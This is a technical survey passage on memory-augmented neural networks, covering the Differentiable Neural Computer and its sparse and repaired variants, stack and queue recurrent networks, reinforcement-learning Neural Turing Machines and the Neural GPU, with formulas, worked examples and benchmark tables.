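The speedup grows with the length of the input, from 3.6 to 18.5 times. On a sequence of 65,536 steps, the standard machine took 5.2 seconds and the parallelizable one 0.28. When the new version processed the same sequence one step at a time, it took 4.0 seconds, so nearly all the gain comes from parallel execution and little from the simpler design. Parallel execution needs more storage, because the machine has to hold the memory contents for every step at once. It also requires the whole sequence in advance, which is available in training because the correct output is already known. A trained machine that writes its own answer loses the speed advantage, because it has to produce each symbol before it can compute the next.

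## The Differentiable Neural Computer

The Neural Turing Machine had no way to free a location whose contents it no longer needed, and nothing ensured that a new write would land on unused memory. It also preserved the order of writes only while the write head stepped through neighbouring locations. If the write head used content-based addressing to jump elsewhere, a read head stepping forward could not follow the jump.

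Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, describe these faults and introduce the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) to address them. The DNC keeps the Neural Turing Machine's controller, grid of N memory locations, soft reads and writes, and content-based addressing. It has one write head and one or more read heads. It replaces the shift to a neighbouring location with two records, one of which locations are in use and one of the order in which it wrote to them.

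### Finding free memory

Each location i has a usage u(i) between 0 (free) and 1 (in use). Writing to a location raises its usage. To lower it, the controller sets a free gate f_r between 0 and 1 for each read head r, and a gate near 1 releases whatever that head has just read. The share of a location's usage that survives is

ψ(i) = Πᵣ [1 − f_r·w_r(i)]

where w_r(i) is the head's weight on location i at the previous step. With w_write standing for the write head's weights at the previous step, the new usage is

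u(i) = [u_old(i) + w_write(i) − u_old(i)·w_write(i)]·ψ(i)

If no head frees a location, a full write to it sets its usage to 1, and a step without a write leaves its usage unchanged.

To choose a place for new data, the machine sorts the locations from least to most used. If φ(j) is the j-th location in that order, its allocation weight is

a(φ(j)) = [1 − u(φ(j))]·u(φ(1))·u(φ(2))···u(φ(j−1))

Suppose three locations have usages of 1, 0.2 and 0.9. The second, which is the least used, gets an allocation weight of 0.8. The third gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the first gets 0. If every location is fully in use, all the weights are zero, and the machine has to free a location before it can allocate again. The sorted order can change abruptly, which breaks differentiability at those points, but Graves and colleagues ignored this when computing gradients and saw no sign that it mattered.

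Two more gates determine the final write weights:

w_write = g_w·[g_a·a + (1 − g_a)·c]

Here c is the content match for the write key. The allocation gate g_a selects between a fresh location and an existing one that needs updating, and a write gate g_w of 0 prevents any writing.

Graves and colleagues tested this on a copy task with ten sequences in a row, 50 vectors in all, and a memory of only ten locations. The trained network freed each location immediately after reading it, then wrote the next sequence into the same space.

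### Recovering the order of writes

The precedence vector p records which location the machine wrote to last:

p = [1 − Σᵢ w_write(i)]·p_old + w_write

A full write replaces p completely, and a step without a write leaves it alone. The temporal link matrix L has one entry for every pair of locations, and L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to i directly after j. Every entry starts at zero, and the diagonal stays there. At each step the other entries change as follows:

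L(i, j) = [1 − w_write(i) − w_write(j)]·L_old(i, j) + w_write(i)·p_old(j)

The first term removes old links to and from a location being rewritten. The second adds a link to that location from the one written just before it.

Suppose the machine writes A, B and C to locations 2, 4 and 1, with all the weight on one location each time.

| Write | Last location written before it | Links afterwards |
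|---|---|---|
| A to location 2 | none | none |
| B to location 4 | 2 | L(4, 2) = 1 |
| C to location 1 | 4 | L(4, 2) = 1 and L(1, 4) = 1 |

A read head follows the links by multiplying its previous weights by the matrix. The forward weights are f(i) = Σⱼ L(i, j)·w_old(j), and the backward weights are b(i) = Σⱼ L(j, i)·w_old(j). A head at location 2 therefore moves forward to 4 and then to 1, reading A, B, C in order although the addresses are scattered. Moving backward from 1, it reads C, B, A. Idle steps between the writes don't affect the order because they change neither p nor L.

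If the machine later frees location 4 and writes D there, both links involving B disappear and a new one leads from C to D. Nothing then leads on from A, because the DNC doesn't join B's two neighbours the way a programmer would when removing an item from a linked list.

Each read head has three modes, and the controller gives them weights π₁, π₂ and π₃ that sum to one:

w_r = π₁·b + π₂·c + π₃·f

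The head can thus move backward, search by content or move forward, or it can blend the three.

### Random graphs and the London Underground

Graves and colleagues then trained DNCs to answer questions about graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by labelled edges. They made random graphs by scattering points in a square and connecting each point to some of its nearest neighbours. The network received each graph as an unordered list of triples, such as "Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line", with numbers in place of the names. There were three tasks:

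- **Traversal.** Given a starting node and a list of edges to follow, name every node along the way.
- **Shortest path.** Given two nodes, output a path between them that is as short as possible.
- **Inference.** Given a node and a relation such as "maternal great uncle", name the node at the other end. Each of the 400 relations stood for a fixed chain of two to five edges. The network never saw these chains and had to work them out from the answers.

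Training followed a curriculum, a series of lessons with gradually larger graphs and harder questions. On traversal and inference, the network moved to the next lesson once it answered 90% of questions correctly, and a tenth of its examples came from earlier lessons so that it wouldn't forget them. On shortest-path questions, it moved on once 80% of its paths were at most one step longer than the shortest path.

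The baseline, the best LSTM from an extensive search over settings, never finished the first traversal lesson and averaged 37% accuracy after almost two million examples. The DNCs averaged 98.8% accuracy on the last lesson after about one million examples.

Graves and colleagues then tested the DNCs, without retraining, on a map of central London's interchange stations and on an invented family tree. The DNCs got 98.8% of seven-step traversals right, 81.8% of four-step family relations, and 55.3% of four-step shortest paths. The shortest-path result is weaker than it looks, because the program let the network choose only among edges that actually left the current station. Traversal mostly requires looking things up, while finding a shortest path requires a search, which the DNC had to carry out in just ten steps without input. These tests show that the procedures work on graphs that were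 not randomly generated, but they are not evidence of length generalization.

The heads' weights show how the DNC traversed the map. It wrote each triple to its own location. While answering, it used one read head to follow the forward links through the list of instructions and the other to search by content for the next connection. To travel east from Oxford Circus on the Central line, it searched with a key that left the destination blank, and the matching location supplied Tottenham Court Road. This method doesn't depend on which stations are on the map.

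### A block puzzle learned by reward

In the last experiment, Graves and colleagues trained the DNC with rewards. The puzzle, Mini-SHRDLU, has up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board, and a move takes the top block of one column and puts it on another. Before moving anything, the network reads up to ten goals, each labelled with a letter and made up of up to six constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2". It then receives one of the letters and must satisfy that goal. The reward was the number of constraints satisfied, with small penalties for illegal moves. One DNC chose the moves and another learned to predict the future reward, so that training could favour moves that turned out better than expected.

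In 20 runs of each kind of network, only the DNC completed the curriculum. Graves and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the first move from the memory contents with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from how common each move was. It could do this right after the DNC had stored the goal, up to about 60 steps before the DNC moved. They conclude that the network had made a plan. The result shows that the memory held enough information to predict the move, but a classifier might also compute the move from a stored description of the goal and the board, even if the network had made no plan.

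In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) compare the stored goals to subroutines that the network can execute on request. The comparison is loose, because for each goal the network receives only a list of conditions to meet, without the steps for meeting them.

### The cost of dense access and the sparse version

The link matrix makes the DNC need even more memory and computation than the Neural Turing Machine. For N memory locations the matrix has N² entries, so 256 locations need 65,536 entries and a million would need a trillion. Graves and colleagues used at most 512 locations in their experiments. They also tried keeping only the few largest links for each location, and the DNC copied sequences as well as it did with the full matrix.

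Rae and colleagues went further and made every operation sparse. In their Sparse Access Memory, an index of the stored vectors finds the few closest matches to a key without comparing it with every location, in time that grows only with the logarithm of N. Writing needs no search at all. The write weights are

w_write = α·[γ·w_read + (1 − γ)·I]

where w_read holds the weights of the previous read, and I is 1 for the location that has gone unused longest and 0 for all others. The controller sets γ to choose between adding to what it has just read and overwriting something stale, and α to control how strongly it writes. During backpropagation, the program undoes the recorded changes to the memory one at a time.

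They built a sparse DNC on the same principle. It stores about eight links per location, and training passes no gradients through them. With 2,048 locations, it ran about 440 times faster than the dense DNC and used about 240 times less storage. At larger sizes, the dense version did not fit in the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Because extra locations need little time or storage, the sparse DNC has no free gates and reuses the location it accessed longest ago.

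### Questions about short stories

The bAbI dataset contains 20 types of question about short computer-generated stories. In one story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and the network must say where the football is. Graves and colleagues trained a single DNC on all 20 types, giving it the text one word at a time. It got 3.8% of the test questions wrong and failed two types, meaning it got more than 5% of the questions of each type wrong. The best earlier network trained on all types together got 7.5% wrong and failed six types.

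That was the best of 20 runs. The average run had 16.7% errors and failed 11 types. Rae and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15 runs of each network:

| Network | Errors, best run | Errors, average run | Types failed, average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 28.7% | 17.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 17.5% | 26.6% | 15.5 |
| DNC | 5.2% | 12.8% | 8.2 |
| Sparse DNC | 2.9% | 6.4% | 4.1 |
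| Sparse Access Memory | 4.1% | 11.5% | 7.1 |
| Sparse Access Memory, dense version | 3.3% | 8.7% | 5.4 |

The last two networks keep track of unused memory but have no temporal links, and on average they did slightly better than the full DNC. Rae and colleagues suspect that the Neural Turing Machine did badly because it can't allocate memory effectively. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018) found in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* that trained DNCs answered these questions almost entirely by content lookup. When they removed the links, the average error was 17.6%, close to the original 16.7%, and the network needed 30% to 70% less storage. Allocation, rather than the links, therefore probably accounts for most of the DNC's advantage on bAbI.

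Franke and colleagues also traced the bad runs to networks that made almost no use of the memory, though these differed from the successful networks only in their starting weights. The controller has a direct connection to the output, and early in training the memory returns mostly noise, so a network can learn to ignore it. The team randomly cut parts of the direct connection during training and kept the internal signals in a steady range, which lowered the average error from 17.6% to 6.3%.

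Nearly every network in these comparisons stayed at about 50% errors on question type 16, where the colour of one animal has to be inferred from another of the same species. Franke and colleagues traced this to the data. The right colour often appears several times in the story, so a network that just counts colours is right more than half the time, and training gets stuck there. When they trained an improved DNC on stories without repeated colours first, it then learned the original task with no errors. A network can thus score poorly because the examples allow an easy shortcut, even when it is able to learn the real procedure.

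### Three faults and their repairs

In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) examined the internals of trained DNCs and found three faults in the memory.

**Lookups compare irrelevant entries.** A key usually specifies only part of a stored vector, because the network wants to retrieve the rest. But cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole vector, so the unknown part affects the score. Suppose the network searches for the tag (1, 0). The right location has this tag followed by data of length 3, so its similarity is 1/√10, or 0.32. Another location has the tag (1, 1) and data of length 1, and it scores higher, at 1/√3, or 0.58. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask that hides the irrelevant entries of both the key and the memory. When the mask hides everything but the tag, the right location scores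 1 and the other 0.71.

Freeing a location lowers its usage but leaves the stored vector in place, so a content search can still find it. If the network marks the start of each sequence with the same tag, a search for the tag finds both the current sequence and old ones. The fix is to multiply each stored vector by ψ(i), which wipes it when the location is freed. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to a key, so the fix relies on a small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the vector is tiny, this constant pushes its score towards zero.

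The links blur when a write spills slightly onto other locations, because the spill weakens those locations' links and adds false ones. These errors compound as the network follows the links. If each step keeps 0.9 of the weight on the right path, only about 0.35 is left after ten steps. The fix is the same sharpening that the Neural Turing Machine applied to its shifts.

Csordás and Schmidhuber tested the repairs on a copy task with up to 14 sequences of up to eight vectors and a memory of 16 locations, so the network had to reuse its memory many times. The original DNC couldn't solve the task. With wiping and sharpening, the network made no errors. It followed the forward links through every sequence, whereas without sharpening it barely used them and relied on content lookup.

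On bAbI, the results depended on the combination:

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original DNC | 16.9% |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3% |
| All three repairs | 11.0% |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% |
| Masking and wiping | 9.5% |

The best reported result is a 43% reduction in error. Masking clearly contributed most. Sharpening didn't help here, probably because the facts needed for an answer are rarely next to each other in the story.

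### Larger inputs and simple procedures

Graves and colleagues reported that a trained DNC could use a larger memory without retraining. This worked for graph traversal, but shortest paths were harder. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) trained DNCs to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 75 edges, using 200 memory locations. When they enlarged the memory to 1,000 locations, accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs of every size, including those the networks had handled before.

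Shamshoum and colleagues blame content-based addressing, which spreads some weight over every location. Suppose the right location has a similarity of 1 to the key, all others have 0, and the key strength is 8. The right location gets a weight of 0.94 among 200 locations, but only 0.75 among 1,000. Dividing the key strength by 0.65, a value they found by trial, raises the weight among 1,000 locations to above 0.99. With this correction, their networks worked on much larger graphs. So the learned procedure can depend on the size of the memory even though the number of trained parameters doesn't.

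The ten planning steps were a further limit, because searching a larger graph generally takes longer. Networks trained with ten steps did poorly on graphs larger than those in training. Networks with one planning step per edge did much better and took about as much computation to train. The ten-step networks also worked only when tested with about 5 to 15 steps, whereas the networks with one step per edge usually reached an answer and then held it for as long as necessary. Even so, some random seeds produced networks that failed on larger inputs. Shamshoum and colleagues could repair such networks by training them further with a random number of extra steps, which stopped them from relying on exact timing. More steps did not help on every task. Associative recall needed no more than ten, and when the task was to cut a graph in two by removing as few edges as possible, a budget that grew with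 the square of the input size made training too difficult.

Reliability is a problem even for very simple procedures. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, reports that a DNC learned to find the minimum of a short array but did not generalize robustly to substantially longer ones. Leon gives no figures, so the severity of the failure is unclear. But the task needs only one stored value and one comparison per item, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain the failure. Leon then set the weights by hand instead of training the procedure.

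In *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, Ofner and Kern (2021) kept the same training but restricted the controller's internal state by compressing it and penalising some of its behaviour. This improved results on input lengths not seen in training, and the two restrictions together let a trained DNC use a larger memory. In the networks that generalized, the controller's state often moved in loops, as it would if the network were repeating the same few instructions for each new item.

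## Recurrent networks with stacks, queues and tapes

Ofner and Kern improved the DNC's results on unfamiliar lengths by restricting its controller. Another approach is to restrict the memory. The heads of the Neural Turing Machine and the DNC can go to any location at any step, so training has to find a useful access pattern among a huge number of useless ones. With a stack, the controller can only push an item on top, pop the top item, or leave the stack alone.

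### A soft stack

In *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, Joulin and Mikolov (2015) attached stacks to a simple recurrent network. Each stack holds single numbers, with s(0) on top. The controller gives weights to push, pop and no action, which sum to one, and the stack carries out all three in those proportions:

- top: s_new(0) = a_push·v + a_pop·s(1) + a_none·s(0)
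- below: s_new(i) = a_push·s(i−1) + a_pop·s(i+1) + a_none·s(i)

Here v is a new number between 0 and 1 that the controller computes. Empty positions hold −1. At the next step, the controller receives the top two numbers along with the next symbol.

Suppose the network reads a stream of strings, each made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and has to predict the next symbol at each step. It can't know when the first b will come, but after that everything up to the start of the next string is predictable. The table shows a pass over aaabbb with pure pushes and pops and v = 1.

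| Symbol read | Top two numbers seen | Action | Stack afterwards | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1, −1 | push | 1 | a or b |
| a | 1, −1 | push | 1, 1 | a or b |
| a | 1, 1 | push | 1, 1, 1 | a or b |
| b | 1, 1 | pop | 1, 1 | b |
| b | 1, 1 | pop | 1 | b |
| b | 1, −1 | pop | empty | a |

At the last b, the −1 in second place means only one item is left, so the next symbol must be an a. The same rule applies however many a's there are.

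Soft actions make the count inexact. The top of the stack should return to −1 at the end of the string, but if the controller puts 0.9 of the weight on the right action and 0.1 on the opposite one, the top reaches only −0.80 after ab, −0.64 after aabb and −0.52 after aaabbb.

Joulin and Mikolov trained their networks on strings with n below 20 and tested them with n up to 60. They removed the controller's own recurrent connections, so the stacks were its only memory. The scores below are the share of lengths each network predicted correctly. A network that handled only the training lengths would score about 33%.

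| Network | aⁿbⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | aⁿb²ⁿ | aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 25% | 23% | 13% | 23% | 33% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 68% | 75% | 100% |
| Ten soft stacks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Ten stacks, actions rounded in tests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rounding the actions to pure pushes and pops fixed the one failure, so the network had learned the right procedure for that task and failed only because it blended the two actions. These tasks are weak evidence that stacks help, though, because the LSTM also did well. It can count by repeatedly adding a constant to a stored value, and Joulin and Mikolov expected a finer search over its settings to bring it to 100% on every task.

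Memorization separates the stack network from the LSTM more clearly. The network reads a string made of two kinds of symbol and must then predict it in reverse. The stack network learned to do this on strings longer than those in training, and the LSTM did not. The stack network also learned binary addition, with the digits of the answer in reverse order. The two numbers together had fewer than 20 digits in training and up to 60 in the tests. One successful network kept each number on its own stack and the carry on another, but other runs failed to generalize. These results required random restarts, in which training is repeated from new starting weights. A variant with a linked list, which has four actions instead of three, was even less stable.

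### The Chomsky hierarchy

A stack suits reversal because the last item in is the first out. Copying needs the items in their original order, which a single stack can't supply directly. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky described in 1956, makes this kind of difference precise. It ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them, where a language is any set of strings. Every machine has a control unit with finitely many states, and the levels differ in the memory attached to it.

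| Level | Memory beyond the states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | none | some a's, then any number of b's |
| Context-free | an unlimited stack | some a's, then as many b's; palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | a tape whose length is limited by the length of the input | a string followed by an exact copy of itself |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. A Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, can recognise still more languages. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compares many network designs by applying the same ranking to tasks that turn one string into another.

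The Chomsky hierarchy is only a rough guide to what a given network can learn. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, yet an LSTM can handle it by counting. Joulin and Mikolov's network has ten stacks, and two are enough to act as a tape, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction.

Context-free languages also differ in whether a stack machine has to guess to recognize them. If a marker shows where the first half of a palindrome ends, the machine can switch from pushing to popping there. Without a marker it has to guess, and a stack that keeps only one version of its contents can't follow several guesses at once. In *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, DuSell and Chiang (2020) built a soft stack that tracks every possible sequence of pushes and pops, in time that grows with the cube of the string's length. Trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols, it learned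 palindromes more reliably than the older stacks, even with a marker, probably because training could compare many ways of using the stack at once. But on strings of up to 100 symbols, the older designs sometimes did better.

### Neural stacks, queues and double-ended queues

In Joulin and Mikolov's design, every soft action mixes neighbouring items. Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* by never changing a stored vector. They gave each vector a strength between 0 and 1, which DuSell and Chiang compare to the thickness of a layer of cake. A pop removes a given thickness from the top, a push adds a new layer, and a read returns the top layers down to a total thickness of 1.

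With pop amount u, the strength of an older item i becomes

s_new(i) = max(0, s(i) − max(0, u − Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ s(j)))

where the sum covers the items above it. The controller then pushes a new vector with a strength d of its choice. The read is

r = Σᵢ min(s(i), max(0, 1 − Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ s(j)))·V(i)

where V(i) is the stored vector. Suppose A has strength 0.9 and B, above it, has 0.6. The read returns 0.6·B + 0.4·A. A pop of 0.8 then removes all of B and 0.2 of A, and a push of C with strength 0.5 makes the next read 0.5·C + 0.5·A. The reads are still blends, but A itself is intact and a later read can return it exactly.

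A neural queue pushes at one end but pops and reads at the other, so the first item in is the first out. A double-ended queue allows pushes, pops and reads at both ends. The neural stack, queue and double-ended queue have no trainable weights of their own, and each grows by at least one vector at every step.

Grefenstette and colleagues attached these memories to an LSTM and trained it on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 128. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the best run of each kind on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols. The last two tasks imitate translation with made-up words.

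| Task | Best plain LSTM | Stack | Queue | Double-ended queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Swap each pair of neighbours | 2% | 0% | 55% | 53% |
| Move verbs behind their objects | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose articles by gender | 99% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The network failed at copying with a stack and at reversal with a queue, but it learned to use a double-ended queue as either. *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026) ranks a queue as equal in computational power to a Turing machine, far above a stack, but that power evidently didn't help the network reverse a string. A machine with a queue can do this by cycling through its contents many times, but this network gets only one step per symbol.

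No design solved the task of swapping neighbouring symbols. The queue networks got 98% of the way through a typical long sequence before their first mistake, which suggests that they had learned to swap pairs but not when to stop. Grefenstette and colleagues suspect that the networks guessed at the end and were right about half the time.

At first, the results depended heavily on the random seed. If the controller starts out popping more than it pushes, each vector disappears one step after it arrives. No later read depends on that vector, so training gets almost no signal that keeping it would have helped. Starting the pop control with a bias of −1 lowers the initial pop amount from about 0.5 to 0.27. With this change, every seed tested succeeded on short copying tasks.

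Researchers still use soft stacks. *StackTrans* (2025) puts them between the layers of a Transformer, and its 360-million-parameter language model outperformed several models two to three times larger.

### Discrete moves and estimated gradients

*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) replaces soft memory access with discrete head movements. Its controller works with an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the heads on the input and memory tapes each move one place left, move one place right or stay still, and the output head either writes a symbol and advances or waits.

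Such a head is always at exactly one location, even after a thousand moves, and it reads exactly what is stored there. Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of the tape's length. But a wrong move puts the head entirely in the wrong place.

The price is that backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a move, just as it can't pass through the choice of a single memory slot. But the controller draws each move at random from probabilities that it computes. These change smoothly with its weights, so the expected reward does too. If p(a) is the probability of a whole sequence of moves a, and R(a) is its reward, the expected reward J and its gradient are

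- J = Σₐ p(a)·R(a)
- ∇J = Σₐ p(a)·∇log p(a)·R(a)

The second line uses the identity ∇p = p·∇log p. There are far too many sequences to sum over, but each term is weighted by p(a), so the network can sample some sequences and average ∇log p(a)·R(a) over them. This gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. Ronald Williams published this method, the Reinforce algorithm, in 1992.

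Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of moving right to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is currently 0.5. Moving right earns a reward of 1, and moving left earns 0. The true slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. A trial that moves right estimates this slope as 0.5, and a trial that moves left estimates it as 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimates average to the true slope, although each one is off by 0.25.

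Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. With a baseline of 0.5, a move right gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a move left gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so every trial gives the exact gradient. With a hundred moves, the noise is much greater and no baseline removes it completely. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a second LSTM, which read the whole input in advance, to predict the baseline at each step. They also credited each move only with the rewards that came after it. The reward was the log probability of the correct output symbols. Ordinary backpropagation still trained what the controller wrote.

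They tried two controllers, an LSTM and one with added direct connections that could pass a symbol unchanged from the input to the memory or the output.

| Task | LSTM | With direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | solved | solved |
| Reduce each triple of identical symbols to one | solved | solved |
| Reverse | failed | solved |
| Copy two or three times | failed | solved |
| Reverse, with an input head that only moves forward | failed | solved |

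Only the last task requires the memory tape. Zaremba and Sutskever write that the copy procedure works at any length, but note that the tapes make copying very easy because the head just steps along the input while the controller outputs what it reads. For the other tasks, they report successes and failures but give no success rates over repeated runs and no separate series of tests on longer inputs.

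Without a curriculum of gradually longer sequences, the system couldn't solve the harder tasks beyond about five symbols. A run either succeeded within 20,000 updates or never did, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern on matching brackets. The system couldn't learn to add long numbers in base 3. It also failed at repeat copy when the input head could only move forward, and its memory head wandered at random. It sorted reasonably well, but with an ad hoc method that relied on the controller's own state. Rewarding only outputs may be part of the problem. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, return to a controller on an external grid but train it on recorded actions instead.

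### Arithmetic with Q-learning

*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler setup without a memory tape. The controller moves a reading head over an input tape or a two-dimensional grid of digits and writes its answer on an output tape. For addition, the numbers are written one above the other, and the controller has to learn to add single digits, move over the grid in the right order and carry. Each correct digit earns a reward of 1, and the first mistake ends the attempt.

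Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ can reduce the value of later rewards. The controller then usually takes the action with the highest Q.

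This standard method failed on most of the tasks, so Zaremba and colleagues made three changes. They divided Q by the number of digits still to be written, because otherwise the same correct move would have a value of 10 in a short problem and 100 in a long one. They updated Q from the rewards over a series of steps (Watkins Q(λ)), because these rewards are more reliable than the network's own early estimates. They also added a penalty that lowers the values of wrong actions.

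Training began with six-step problems and added four steps each time the network mastered the current length, until it could solve problems of length 100. A run counted as successful if the network got all 50 test problems of length 100 exactly right. The table gives success rates over ten random seeds. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to the LSTM.

| Task and controller | Standard, length 100 | With all changes, length 100 | With all changes, length 1,000 |
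|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, GRU | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse, GRU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse, feedforward | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow arrows on a grid, GRU | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Follow arrows on a grid, feedforward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers, GRU | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Add three numbers, GRU, easier early lessons | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiply by a single digit, GRU | 0% | 100% | 0% |

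In every run without the easier early lessons, the model failed to learn to add three numbers. Learning to add two numbers took a median of 250 minutes in base 2 and 21 minutes in base 10, probably because in base 2 a wrong series of moves still produces the right digit, and earns a reward, about half the time.

With ordinary Q-learning, enlarging the controller from 200 to 600 hidden units cut the success rate on copying from 90% of runs to 30%. To find out why, Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct moves during training and examined networks that had learned to reverse up to ten digits. On a longer string, the LSTM's choice of direction became less certain after about ten steps, because it had learned roughly when to turn around as well as which symbol to turn at. The feedforward controller didn't learn this timing because it has no hidden state in which to count steps, but without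 that state it also can't store a carry.

Even the successful networks began to make mistakes on the harder tasks at thousands of digits. This also happened when the correct moves were supplied in training, so Q-learning wasn't the cause. The head's position is exact, but the controller stores the carry in a continuous hidden state, where errors can build up. Multiplying by a single digit needs nine carry values, compared with two for adding two numbers, which may be why multiplication failed first. As one remedy, Zaremba and colleagues suggest making the hidden state discrete as well.

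## The Neural GPU

The Neural GPU, described in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), writes the whole input into a grid of numbers and updates every cell at once with the same small rule. It repeats the update for as many steps as the input has symbols, then reads the answer off the grid. It has no heads and no separate controller. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the design to a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple operations in parallel.

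The design also allows more computation than a recurrent network that takes one step per symbol. Such a network does work proportional to the input's length n, but schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² operations on digits. The Neural GPU updates about n cells in each of n steps, so its work also grows with n².

### One rule for every cell

In the main experiments the grid is four cells wide and as long as the input, and each cell holds 24 numbers. The first column starts with a learned vector for each input symbol, and everything else starts at zero. The update is based on convolution, so each new number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the three-by-three block of cells around it, with the same weights everywhere on the grid.

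Kaiser and Sutskever combine three convolutions with gates borrowed from the GRU. If s is the grid, ∗ is convolution and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, then

- u = σ(U′∗s + B′)
- r = σ(U″∗s + B″)
- s_new = u⊙s + (1 − u)⊙tanh(U∗(r⊙s) + B)

The U's and B's are trained weights, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The old number stays where the update gate u is 1 and is replaced by a new one, computed from the neighbourhood, where u is 0. The reset gate r controls which old numbers count in that computation. Each step consists of two such updates, each with its own weights. The whole network has about 30,000 weights, whatever the length of the input.

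A hand-written rule can add two binary numbers using only local updates. In the sum 7 + 1, with the lowest digit on the left, 7 is 1110 and 1 is 1000. Each cell holds one digit of each number and a carry, which starts at 0. At every step, a cell sets its carry to 1 if at least two of the three bits in the cell to its left are 1. Its answer digit is 1 if an odd number of its own three bits are 1.

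| Step | Carries | Answer digits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 | 8 |

When the Neural GPU adds two numbers, a carry moves one cell per step, and the answer is wrong until the carry reaches its last cell. Most carries stop after a cell or two, so most additions take fewer steps than one with a long carry.

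Kaiser and Sutskever made the task harder by writing the two numbers one after the other, so the network had to bring matching digits together as well as add them. They chose this format because a machine with a fixed number of states can add numbers whose digits are already aligned.

A cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells with discrete states and one local rule, can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. This made it plausible that a Neural GPU could do so too. Kaiser and Sutskever also call their design Turing-complete, but the argument from cellular automata only partly supports this claim. As *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) points out, the argument assumes unlimited cells, while a Neural GPU has only as many as its input provides.

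### From 20 bits to 2,000

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples of each length. They compared it with Joulin and Mikolov's stack network and with an LSTM with attention, a soft read over the whole input at each step. The scores are each model's exact-match accuracy on its best run.

| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
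|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The Neural GPU was the first neural network to learn long multiplication in a way that worked on numbers much longer than those it was trained on. It also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate sequences and to sort bits, with no errors on any length tested. With only 100 training examples of each length, some runs still learned addition that worked at 200 bits. The model failed to learn decimal multiplication, even with 128 numbers per cell.

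### Getting a deep network to train

For two 20-bit numbers the input is 41 symbols long, so the training signal has to pass back through 82 updates. Kaiser and Sutskever used several devices to make this work:

- **Curriculum.** The network moved on to longer numbers once it got, for instance, 90% of the current length right. A fifth of the training batches used a random length between 1 and 20.
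- **Gradient noise.** They added random noise to each gradient and reduced it as training went on.
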